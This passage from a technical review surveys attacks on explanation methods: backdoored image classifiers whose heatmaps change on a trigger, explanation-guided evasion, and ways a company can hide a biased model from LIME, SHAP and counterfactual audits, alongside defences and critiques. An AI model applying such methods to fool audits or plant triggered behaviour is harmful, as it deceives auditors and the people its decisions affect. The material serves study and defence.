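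where r is the heatmap the attacker wants for that image. For an ordinary image, r is the heatmap that the original model gave. For an image with the trigger, r is a pattern of the attacker's choice. The model therefore learns to behave normally until it receives the trigger.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet20 network that was 91.9% accurate. The trigger was a small white square with a black border, covering 1.6% of the image, and the target heatmap showed a square. The attacks targeted simple gradients, Grad-CAM and a propagation-based method. The manipulated models were 90.9% to 91.8% accurate on ordinary images. On images with the trigger, accuracy was about 89% for Grad-CAM and the propagation-based method, but it fell as low as 81.6% for gradients, so the attack on gradients only roughly preserved the prediction. A tester who didn't know the trigger would not have seen this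 loss.

A model can also learn several triggers at once. Noppel and colleagues trained networks in which a square, a triangle, a circle and a cross each produced a heatmap of the matching shape. They describe the results as nearly flawless on visual inspection, but when they attacked gradients and used structural dissimilarity as the distance, the models kept their accuracy without learning the false explanations. Those heatmaps scored about 0.5 on average against their targets, where 0 means identical and 0.5 means no structural similarity.

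The attacker needs control of the training process, which is plausible when a company outsources training or an intruder replaces a model file. Someone must then add the trigger to the input, but this requires no calculation and no further access to the model. The same trigger works on any image, whereas Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's attacks require a new calculation for each one.

The paper also includes versions in which the trigger changes both the heatmap and the prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) adds a composite attack that poisons the training data to control the prediction and alters the individual image to control the heatmap.

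A model backdoored to fool one explanation method usually doesn't fool another, so a defender could run several methods and look for disagreement. An attacker could respond by training the model to fool all of them at once, which Noppel and colleagues left for later work. The attack also changes the model's weights more than an ordinary backdoor does, but a defender would probably need a clean copy of the model to notice.

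### What the defences achieve

The curvature argument led to a defence. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the heatmap from a copy of the network in which softplus units with a low β, around 1, replace the ReLU units, while the original network still makes the predictions. The smoothed copy recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images, and its heatmaps remained much harder to falsify even when the attacker knew about the defence. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

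In the two-pixel example, smoothing with β = 1 changes the gradient at (1.01, 1.00) from (1, 0) to about (0.50, 0.50), and swapping the two values then makes almost no difference. The heatmap is now stable, but it explains a slightly different model from the one that makes the prediction. It gives both pixels equal importance, although the model that makes the prediction responds only to p at that point.

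Another approach is to change how the model is trained. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model as they train it and add the resulting images, with correct labels, to the training data. This is meant to protect predictions, and *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it also protects Grad-CAM heatmaps. The paper compares three ordinary versions of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) with six defences designed to protect explanations. Three of the six, marked here with an X, extend the ordinary versions by penalising the model during training when an attack shifts its heatmap or when its heatmaps drift away from those of the original model.

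The table shows CIFAR-10 results for an attack that tries to make the heatmap show a square without changing the prediction. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The training times are from runs against a similar attack that also changes the prediction.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Heatmaps successfully falsified | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
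| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | – |
| PGD-AT (ordinary) | 76.1% | 0.3% | 91 s |
| TRADES (ordinary) | 79.8% | 0.3% | 96 s |
| MART (ordinary) | 74.6% | 0.1% | 95 s |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 607 s |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 589 s |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 606 s |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 612 s |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 757 s |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 120 s |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the false heatmaps, even though its training examples attack only the prediction. Most of the dedicated defences did far worse and took longer to train. Ordinary adversarial training also protected heatmaps against the other types of attack in the study, including dual attacks, but it protected predictions less well. Under the dual attack with the square as its target, models trained with the three versions of ordinary adversarial training classified only 32% to 38% of images correctly,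 although almost none of the heatmaps showed the square.

A defender also doesn't have to guess which false heatmap an attacker will want. Hahnemann and colleagues used the explanation-aware methods to train models against heatmaps that highlighted the left half of the image, then attacked them with heatmaps that targeted the right half, and vice versa. At most 1% of these attacks succeeded.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. Hahnemann and colleagues report losses of 5 to 22 percentage points for earlier techniques, although ATEX lost only about 4. The ordinary versions lost about 12 to 17. Few hospitals would accept a classifier that makes two or three times as many mistakes to get more reliable heatmaps.

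They conclude that ordinary adversarial training is better than the specialised defences. X-TRADES is an exception when the attacker wants to preserve the prediction. It stopped the false square just as well and lost less than 4 points of accuracy. It took about six times as long to train and, when trained this way, did little to protect predictions, but a defender who cares mainly about heatmaps might reasonably prefer it. X-PGD-AT and X-MART may have failed partly because the search for training settings found no satisfactory ones for them.

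Hahnemann and colleagues don't know why ordinary adversarial training works so well here. It may flatten the output surface around the training images, which would fit the curvature argument. They expect the result to hold for larger images and networks, but they tested only Grad-CAM on one small network with 32-by-32-pixel images. Ghorbani and colleagues found small images harder to attack, so the result needs testing at ImageNet size before anyone relies on it.

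Adversarial training also does not protect against an attacker who can retrain the model afterwards. Heo and colleagues manipulated an adversarially trained ResNet50 so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the wrong region, while the model stayed resistant to ordinary evasion attacks.

### Certified heatmaps

All of these defences rest on experiments, so a stronger attack could still defeat them. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a mathematical guarantee for individual pixels. The procedure makes many noisy copies of an image and computes a heatmap for each. In every heatmap, it marks a fixed share of the pixels, those ranked highest, as important and the rest as unimportant. It certifies a pixel that gets the same mark in a large enough majority of the copies and abstains on the others.

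The certificate guarantees, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that the pixel's majority mark will stay the same however an attacker alters the image within a certain distance of the original. The procedure needs only the finished heatmaps, so it works with any attribution method. The paper evaluates 12 methods on five ImageNet models.

The permitted distance depends on the amount of noise and the size of the majority. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.25 and a required majority of 75% give a straight-line distance of about 0.17 over all pixel values together. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8 out of 255 is still hard to see, but it moves the image by about 12.2, roughly 70 times as far. The certificate therefore rules out only much weaker attacks than those in the experiments above. More noise extends the distance but makes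 the heatmaps less informative.

The guarantee covers only the majority marks, so an attacker can still falsify the ordinary heatmap. It also doesn't show that the model relies on the certified pixels. A method that highlighted the centre of every image would easily receive certificates, because its heatmap never changes. For the same reason, a model retrained to highlight the border of every image could receive valid certificates for its false heatmaps.

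## Using explanations to mislead a classifier

An attacker who wants a wrong prediction can use an explanation to choose which features to change. If a person will check the explanation, the attacker may also have to keep it looking normal after the prediction changes, which makes the attack harder.

### Choosing which features to change

*EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) adds an explanation step to existing evasion attacks. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on an image and calculates SHAP values for the original image. A positive value means the pixel supported the correct class. The attacker then undoes the changes to pixels with negative values, except where this would restore the correct prediction. If the image still doesn't fool the model, the attacker makes small random changes to pixels with positive values, within the original limit on the size of the change.

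The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. FGS takes one step along the gradient, PGD takes many small steps, and C&W searches for the smallest change that misleads the classifier. HopSkipJump and SPSA only use queries to the classifier.

| Model | Attack | Success alone | Success with EG-Booster | Number of changed pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
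| MNIST | FGS | 28.2% | 89.7% | +14% |
| MNIST | C&W | 99.1% | 99.7% | −15% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 91.1% | 92.3% | −51% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 14.0% | 28.9% | −36% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 99.2% | 99.2% | −52% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | SPSA | 10.8% | 23.5% | −42% |

The average gain in success rate was 28.8 percentage points on MNIST but only about 6 on CIFAR-10. Weak attacks gained the most. C&W gained almost nothing, though on CIFAR-10 it changed only about half as many pixel values.

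Making fewer changes doesn't necessarily reduce the number of queries, because EG-Booster checks the model's prediction again as it undoes changes one by one. It took an average of 27 seconds per image on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 82 seconds on the adversarially trained one. These extra attempts also make it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from SHAP. Measuring that would require running the same steps on randomly chosen pixels.

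The refused loan from the worked example shows how SHAP can be a poor guide to which feature an attacker should change. The Shapley values were 1 for income and −2 for debt, so EG-Booster's rule would change the debt and leave the income alone. Approval would then require cutting debt by 1, although raising income by 0.5 would be enough. The gradient shows directly that income needs the smaller change, and an attacker with white-box access already has the gradient. This may partly explain why the strongest white-box attack gained so little.

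Amich and Eshete say that SHAP needs no access to the model, which would make the method suitable for black-box attacks. However, they used Deep SHAP, which an outsider could not have run on the target. This matters less for their stated purpose of helping developers test their own models.

Guidance from explanations may help more when features are binary. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) compares evasion attacks with and without this guidance on several datasets, including malware data. Guidance reduced accuracy under attack by a further 13.4% on average. On one dataset with binary features, almost every model failed completely, probably because a single change flips a binary feature. Other researchers have used explanations to choose which words or graph edges to change.

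### Changing the prediction but not the heatmap

An ordinary evasion attack often changes the heatmap, which could alert an analyst. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed how to avoid this. Their attacker minimises

−log fₜ(x′) + λ · ‖g(f, x′) − m‖²,

where fₜ(x′) is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's chosen class t, and m is the heatmap the attacker wants, usually the original one. The number λ balances the two goals, and ε again limits the change to each pixel value. The attacker needs full access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

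The attacks targeted gradient maps, CAM, MASK and RTS. CAM is a forerunner of Grad-CAM. MASK searches for a small region whose replacement with noise lowers the class score, and RTS is a separate network trained to produce heatmaps. MASK was the hardest to attack because it runs a search to produce each heatmap, so the attacker has to alternate between updating the heatmap and updating the image.

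The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, two networks and randomly chosen target classes. The attack succeeded on every picture with gradient maps, CAM and RTS, and on 96% to 98% of pictures with MASK. Ordinary PGD fooled the classifier about as often but changed the heatmaps more. The next table gives the average difference from the original heatmap on ResNet-50, where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum difference.

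| Explanation method | Ordinary PGD | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues also measured overlap, the area highlighted in both heatmaps divided by the area highlighted in either. They counted a heatmap as plausible if its overlap with the original was above 0.5, and the average overlap exceeded this threshold for all four methods. But the threshold comes from object detection, and a careful radiologist might notice a heatmap that overlaps the usual one by only half.

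The attacker can also choose a false heatmap to go with the false prediction, which makes this a dual attack. When the target heatmap was a random rectangle or circle, the classifier still gave the chosen class at least 99% of the time. CAM heatmaps came very close to the target. Gradient maps were more resistant, with an average distance of 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the original. Other researchers have applied the dual attack to time series.

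Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack works because each explanation method captures only one aspect of the model. Images designed to preserve the gradient map changed the CAM heatmap about as much as an ordinary attack did. The earlier defence of comparing several explanation methods might therefore work here too.

Some explanations must change when the model's output changes. SHAP values and integrated gradients sum to the output minus a fixed baseline, so if the output rises by 1, the individual values must change by at least 1 in total. In the loan example, moving from refusal to approval raised the score by 1 and changed the Shapley values by 0.8 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this limit for integrated gradients. The limit probably does little to protect image classifiers, because the attacker can spread the change over about 150,000 pixel values.

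A normal-looking heatmap may not be enough to fool a person. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) points out that people who see the input and the prediction can often spot the mistake. Someone looking at a dog won't believe it is a truck just because the heatmap highlights the dog. The risk is greater in difficult tasks such as medical diagnosis. If a doctor has already made a mistake, an attacker could even make the model agree with it.

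For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' test on skin lesions is more worrying than their ImageNet results. They attacked a competition-winning classifier that distinguishes seven conditions. The average overlap between the original and attacked heatmaps was above 0.62 for all four explanation methods, so a doctor would see the usual region highlighted next to the wrong diagnosis.

Stable heatmaps protect against attacks that preserve the prediction, but they can be harmful when an attack changes it, because the heatmap should then change too. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of RTS to produce different heatmaps for attacked images, which made the attack visible again without noticeably affecting ordinary images. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead add explanation constraints to adversarial training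 to protect both the prediction and the explanation.

### Attacking without access to the model

*AdvEdge*, by Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, uses the heatmap to guide its changes to the image and also aims to preserve the heatmap. It has nearly the same objective as the joint attack, but concentrates the changes on edges within the highlighted part of the image.

*Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) presents a black-box successor, QuScore. The attacker uses AdvEdge on their own model to make five altered images, then sends them to the target. If none of them fools it, the attacker picks two of the images and compares how far each lowers the target's confidence in the correct class. The attacker mixes their pixels, taking about 70% from the image that lowers it more, makes a few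 random changes and replaces the other image with the result. The attacker repeats this until the target makes a mistake or the number of queries reaches 50,000.

The attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of images. On ImageNet, the average number of queries ranged from 158 to 480 depending on the models, but the median was five, which was also the number of starting images. So in most cases, images made for one model worked on another without further search.

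An attack counts as successful here if the classifier gives any wrong answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues required a particular one. The genetic search also doesn't take the heatmap into account, and depends on the starting images to keep it similar. This worked well for gradient maps, with a median overlap above 0.9 on every dataset, but results for CAM varied more on two of the target networks. A later attack, *SingleADV*, targets images from one class and is designed not to affect other classes. Its average success rate was 74%.

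### Malware and other security models

Security analysts often use explanations to decide whether an alert is real. In *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) attacked models on three security datasets without access to the models' internals. One version of the attack misleads both the classifier and the explanation report, and another changes only the explanation, so Pachl and colleagues list the paper in two columns of their table.

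Severi and colleagues' attack on malware classifiers uses explanations before the model is deployed. They used SHAP to choose which features of a file should carry a backdoor trigger that lets malware pass as harmless, because SHAP identifies features that already strongly influence the classifier. This is an attack on the prediction, since the attacker does not need to falsify an explanation or even see one after training.

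### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people recognise, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies attacks on a model that classifies 15 bird species using 312 concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1.

The last step of this model is linear, so a formula gives the smallest change to the concept values that moves an example from its class y to another class t:

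δ = m(wₜ − w_y) / ‖wₜ − w_y‖².

Here w contains the concept weights for each class, and m is the current lead of y over t. The same formula gives the nearest counterfactual in the loan example, with m = 1 and a weight difference of (2, −1).

Such an attack targets both the explanation and the prediction, because the concepts are the explanation and the class can't change unless at least one concept value does. But a user might not notice the change. Its reported size for the undefended model is 0.46. Spread evenly over 312 concepts, that would move each by less than 0.03, and a display that shows only "yes" or "no" would look almost the same.

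There is little evidence that the attack would work in practice. Sridhar calculates these changes directly on the concept values, but an outsider can change only the picture. The paper shows just two altered pictures that fool the model. It also proves that the pixels must change by at least a certain amount, but it doesn't show that a change close to that minimum would work.

The paper's defence trains the model to require larger concept changes. According to the abstract, it raises the required change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original. In the detailed results, however, the model with a value of 4,249 is 61.6% accurate, compared with 72.2% without the defence. The setting Sridhar recommends keeps 70.2% accuracy, but its value is only 14.3. A value of 4,249 also can't be an ordinary distance to the nearest other class. Two lists of 312 numbers between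 0 and 1 are never more than about 17.7 apart, and a model that still distinguishes several species must change its prediction somewhere within that range.

Brown and Kvinge's attack on TCAV differs because TCAV explains a model that has already been trained. They altered the example pictures that define a concept, which makes the explanation false but doesn't change the model's predictions.

### Are these attacks easier than attacks on explanations?

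Pachl and colleagues write that XAI-enhanced attacks on predictions have "increased feasibility and lower execution barriers" compared with attacks on explanations. The access requirements and baselines give only limited support for this claim.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result compared with the same kind of attack without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| EG-Booster | Whatever the ordinary attack needs, plus SHAP values | Up to 61.5 percentage points more success, but almost no gain for C&W |
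| Joint attack on classifier and heatmap | Full access to the classifier and the explanation method | Similar success, with heatmaps closer to the originals |
| QuScore | The target's class scores and a separate model to prepare images | No comparison |
| Concept bottleneck attack | Concept values and the weights of the last layer | No comparison |

The joint attack needs as much access as the white-box attacks on heatmaps, but some attacks on explanations need little access, including *eXIAA* and the explanation-only version of Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack.

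QuScore is the most practical of the four for an outsider, but it never uses the target's explanations and would fool the classifier just as well if the service provided none. It needs little access because it relies on ordinary black-box evasion, and preserving the heatmap only adds a constraint.

Of the four, only EG-Booster has a measured gain in success from using explanations, but its boosted attack uses extra queries, so the comparison doesn't meet the test that Oksuz and colleagues propose. The attackers in these studies calculated their own explanations or managed without them. Until someone runs that test with a service's own explanations, there is little reason to think that hiding explanations from customers would prevent evasion.

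## Tabular data: hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

In tabular data, each row usually describes a person, and each column is a feature such as age or debt. The most likely attacker here is the company that owns the model. It wants to keep using a biased model while convincing customers and regulators that the model is fair.

### Recognising the explanation method's queries

LIME and SHAP query the model with altered copies of a person's record, and many of these copies don't look like real people. Random noise can turn a yes-or-no field into 0.37, and mixing values from different records can produce a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a system that exploits this:

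e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased model, ψ is a model that does not use the sensitive feature, and e is the combined system that the company deploys. For real people, e uses f to make decisions. The explanation method mostly sends unrealistic records, which e passes to ψ, so the explanation mostly describes ψ. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked in a similar way, with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only while the test was running.

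To build the detector, the company alters its own records the way LIME or SHAP would. It then trains an ordinary classifier, here a random forest, to tell the altered records from the originals.

In the experiments, f based its decisions only on the sensitive feature. On two of the datasets, ψ used a made-up column unrelated to race. On German Credit, it used an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. COMPAS contains data on Florida defendants, including their predicted risk of reoffending. The table shows how often ψ's feature replaced the sensitive one as the most important in the explanation.

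| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Real decisions that still matched f in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | White share of the population | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the made-up column's coefficient went from 0 to 0.42.

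The attack on LIME changed no decisions on real records, but the attack on SHAP changed some because the detector misclassified real records as artificial and passed them to ψ. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of the decisions changed. If ψ matched f half the time by chance, the detector must have misclassified about half of the real communities, which would mean the system hid its bias partly by discriminating less.

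SHAP was also harder to fool when ψ used two made-up columns. The attack then moved the sensitive feature out of first place in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP values add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

The attack depends on the detector's accuracy, measured on COMPAS with the F1 score, where 1 means a perfect detector. Against LIME, the attack had little effect with a weak detector but worked very well once the score passed about 0.8. Against SHAP, it began to work at about 0.45 and improved gradually as the score rose, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. Changing LIME's settings or the number of reference points in SHAP didn't help the auditor.

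If a system decides real cases by race alone, an auditor can easily detect the bias without explanations by comparing the system's real decisions for Black and white defendants. The attack therefore works only on an auditor who relies on explanations.

### Making the queries look real

The attack fails if the detector can't distinguish the explanation method's queries from real records. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) therefore replaces random alterations with records from generators trained to produce realistic data. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference records close to the record being explained. The attack affected Neighbourhood SHAP less than it affected KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that Slack and colleagues fooled.

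These defences also change what the explanation means. In one example, a feature had a negative ordinary SHAP value but a positive Neighbourhood SHAP value when the neighbourhood was small. Realistic sampling is also limited when features are strongly correlated. If everyone in one district belongs to the same ethnic group, no realistic record combines that district with another ethnicity, so the explanation can't show whether the model used district or ethnicity. The auditor also needs enough trustworthy data to train the generator.

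An auditor can also look for the switch between the two models. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, introduced CAD-Detect, which compares the system's behaviour on real records with its behaviour on altered ones. A large difference suggests that a second model is handling the altered records. But a system with no hidden second model may also behave strangely on records unlike its training data, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Their other method, CAD-Defend, filters out the attack's effect. According to *Crushing the Evidence* (2026), the two methods reliably catch this type of attack. That paper also proposes a new evasion aimed at auditors with white-box access.

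Comparing explanation methods could help here, as with heatmaps, because the systems that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) tests combinations of the two on COMPAS. The company could respond by training its detector on both kinds of altered record, although systems built to fool SHAP only sometimes fooled LIME.

### Choosing the data behind the explanation

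Realistic sampling doesn't help if the company chooses the sample. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which the auditor already knows that a model gives women lower scores than men on average. The company says the gap comes from legitimate features. To check this, the auditor calculates SHAP values for pairs of one woman and one man and averages them. For each pair, the values show how much each feature contributes to the difference between the two scores, so the averages add up to the gap between the groups.

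For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of its records. It picks the women at random but gives some men a higher chance of selection, using weights that minimise

size of gender's average SHAP value + λ · distance between the weighted men's scores and all men's scores.

The second term matters because the auditor has the scores of everyone in the dataset and can compare them with the scores in the sample.

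This works only if gender affects the score more for some people than for others. Suppose that being male raises the score by 0.30 for half of the men and by 0.05 for the rest. A fair sample gives an average of 0.175. If 90% of the sampled men come from the second group, the average falls to 0.075. If the model added the same amount for every man, the choice of men would not affect the average.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on four datasets, with 200 people in each sample. The sensitive feature's SHAP value typically fell by about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank marketing dataset, and by about half on Communities and Crime and on Adult Income, a US census dataset. In one Adult Income example, gender moved from first to sixth place among the features that lowered women's scores. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the selection, but they detected the changes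 made by Baniecki and Biecek's earlier genetic algorithm, which altered the reference data without keeping it close to the original.

The attack leaves the model unchanged, and the auditor can reproduce the false explanation with standard software. However, it works only if the company chooses the records. An auditor who picked them at random from the full list of scores would prevent the attack, unless the company also falsified the records. The attack also handles only one sensitive feature at a time, apart from some preliminary tests, and applies only to versions of SHAP that ignore correlations between features.

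Partial dependence plots have a similar weakness. Such a plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To calculate the point for age 50, the software sets everyone's age to 50, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the predictions:

PD(z) = (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ with the chosen feature set to z).

The result depends on the other features of the N people in the dataset. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) alter those features until the plot matches a target curve, without changing the model or the plotted feature. They use gradients for neural networks and a genetic algorithm for other models. The genetic algorithm makes random changes to many copies of the dataset, combines their columns and keeps the copies whose plots come closest to the target curve.

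In the paper's example, a model predicts heart attacks, and the auditor wants to know whether it uses the patient's sex. The developer alters three other columns so that the plot shows about 0.5 for both sexes. Another altered dataset makes the same model look unfair, so someone could also use this method to discredit a model.

Complex models were often easier to misrepresent. On the heart data, the average squared change in the plot for age rose from 1 to 321 millionths when a gradient boosting model grew from 10 trees to 320. Even the larger figure is a typical shift of only about 2 percentage points, which might change the shape of a curve but not the overall level of risk. Random forests showed the opposite trend, with the change falling from 62 to 13 millionths. The attack assumes that the auditor never sees the original data.

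### Offering a fairer model as the explanation

A company can also explain a complicated model with a simpler one, called a surrogate, that makes mostly the same decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that it can choose a surrogate much fairer than the real model. Their surrogates are short lists of if-then rules. Their program, LaundryML, searches for lists that minimise

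(1 − β) · disagreement with the real model + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules.

Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. The program produces many lists, and the company shows the auditor whichever suits it best.

They tested this by treating part of each dataset as a hypothetical group of people suing over the model's decisions. On Adult Income, the real model had an unfairness of 0.13. The best surrogate had 0.058 and agreed with the real model on 90.8% of the people. An auditing tool ranked gender second in importance in the real model and last in the surrogate. On COMPAS, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%. About a quarter of the defendants would have received an explanation that contradicted the model's decision about them, and at least some of them would probably have noticed.

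Explaining one decision at a time avoids this problem, because the surrogate has to match only that person's result. The program searched for a separate list for each of 2,634 women the Adult Income model had rejected. With β = 0.9, it found each woman a list that also rejected her and had zero unfairness among similar people.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that surrogates fitted to the people who complain can also justify later decisions about other people, and even decisions by other models. An auditor may therefore fail to expose such a surrogate by testing it on new people, although agreement with the model tended to be slightly lower for them in the 2019 experiments. The researchers conclude that detection will be difficult in practice. They propose instead calculating how widely unfairness varies among all surrogates that closely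 match the model. A wide range shows that a company has room to choose a flattering surrogate, but not that it has done so.

The 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

### Giving one group easier advice

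Auditors sometimes use counterfactual explanations to compare how much men and women would have to change to get a loan. Many programs find the counterfactual by starting from the applicant's record and improving it in small steps until no small step helps. If there are several possible stopping points, the result depends on where the search starts.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models together with a small change to the input, δ, that alters the result of the search for a counterfactual explanation. When the search starts from the original records, it finds similarly difficult routes to approval for men and women. When it starts from a man's record plus δ, it finds a much easier route. The company can therefore add δ only to men's records, while an auditor who doesn't know δ sees equal treatment. In one illustration, δ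 changed a man's age by only half a year.

They tested four search methods on German Credit and Communities and Crime. Adding δ made the advice easier to follow by shortening the distance between the original record and the counterfactual by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. The effect was largest on Communities and Crime with the search method of Wachter and colleagues. Without δ, the average distance was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for the others. Adding δ reduced the distance for the others to 1.8. The manipulated models lost at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Some of them would have failed a careful audit, because with the search method DiCE the distances on the same dataset differed even without δ, at 49.6 for majority-Black communities and 42.6 for the others.

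The simplest defence is to start the counterfactual search from a randomly perturbed copy of the record. This reduced the advantage for Wachter's method to a factor of 1.2 and the manipulated model's accuracy to 75.3%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model. Only the attacker's model loses accuracy, because how someone searches for counterfactuals doesn't affect an honest model's predictions.

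Letting the search change fewer features also weakened the attack, with little effect on accuracy, but it leaves fewer kinds of advice to offer. Using a model with a quarter of the parameters weakened the attack too, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, and an honest company that used a smaller model would probably lose accuracy as well.

The company also has to know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because public agencies often publish their tests. They left open whether a model built to fool one search method would also fool another.

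### Why one explanation can't prove honesty

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a customer of a remote service can't tell from a single explanation whether the service is lying about why it made a decision. They compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them some other reason.

The attack divides the features into legitimate ones and forbidden ones, such as age or sex. A service uses all of them to make a decision about a customer. It then creates a second classifier that uses only the legitimate features and gives that customer the same decision, and it explains this classifier instead of the one it used. The explanation is consistent with the customer's record and the decision, which are all the customer can check.

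Such a classifier always exists. For example, one could reject anyone with the same legitimate features as this customer and accept everyone else. That rule would make an odd explanation, but there are many others. For every classifier that rejects this customer, another reverses all its decisions and accepts them, so half of all possible classifiers on the legitimate features reject this customer.

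Several queries can expose the lie. If two people have the same legitimate features but get different decisions, the service must be using a forbidden feature. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an incoherent pair. Every model that uses forbidden features has at least one such pair.

Finding a pair can take a long time. One test used 30 neural networks trained on German Credit, with employment, age, foreign status and a combined sex-and-status field treated as forbidden. Swapping all four between real profiles changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only the sex-and-status field changed it in 0.27%.

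If each test exposes the model with probability p, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Le Merrer and Trédan report that a customer needs 160 pairs to be 99% confident when swapping all four features, and 2,555 when swapping only sex and status. By this formula, those counts give 99.9% confidence, and 99% confidence takes 107 and about 1,700 pairs, respectively. Even these lower counts are far too many for a rejected applicant, and the service could block anyone who sent so many queries. A regulator with unrestricted access could run the test in minutes, but finding no pair that exposed the model would not prove that it was honest.

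The test uses only the model's decisions, so false explanations can't affect it. It would probably also expose the system that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME. Changing only the race in a real record usually leaves it realistic, so the detector would pass both versions to f, which decides by race.

### When an outsider changes the input

In computer security, the attacker may create the input, for example by designing a phishing page to get past a filter. Analysts who use SHAP to understand alerts may then see misleading explanations, even if the attacker is only trying to change the prediction. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, July 2026) measured this on one dataset of phishing pages and three of network traffic, using black-box attacks on random forests and XGBoost, two types of model made of decision trees.

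The attacks changed each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. ZOO estimates gradients by changing one feature at a time, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. The table gives the average accuracy over all attack strengths from zero to the maximum. The last column is the Explainability Stability Index, calculated with ZOO. The index is 1 minus the average ratio of the change in SHAP values at each strength to the change at the maximum strength.

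| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Average accuracy, ZOO | Average accuracy, Square Attack | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
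| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

ZOO rarely changed XGBoost's predictions on three of the datasets, but XGBoost was still vulnerable to Square Attack. A tree model's output stays constant over small ranges and then jumps, so ZOO usually measures a gradient of zero and makes almost random changes to the input. On those three datasets, these changes still altered XGBoost's SHAP values.

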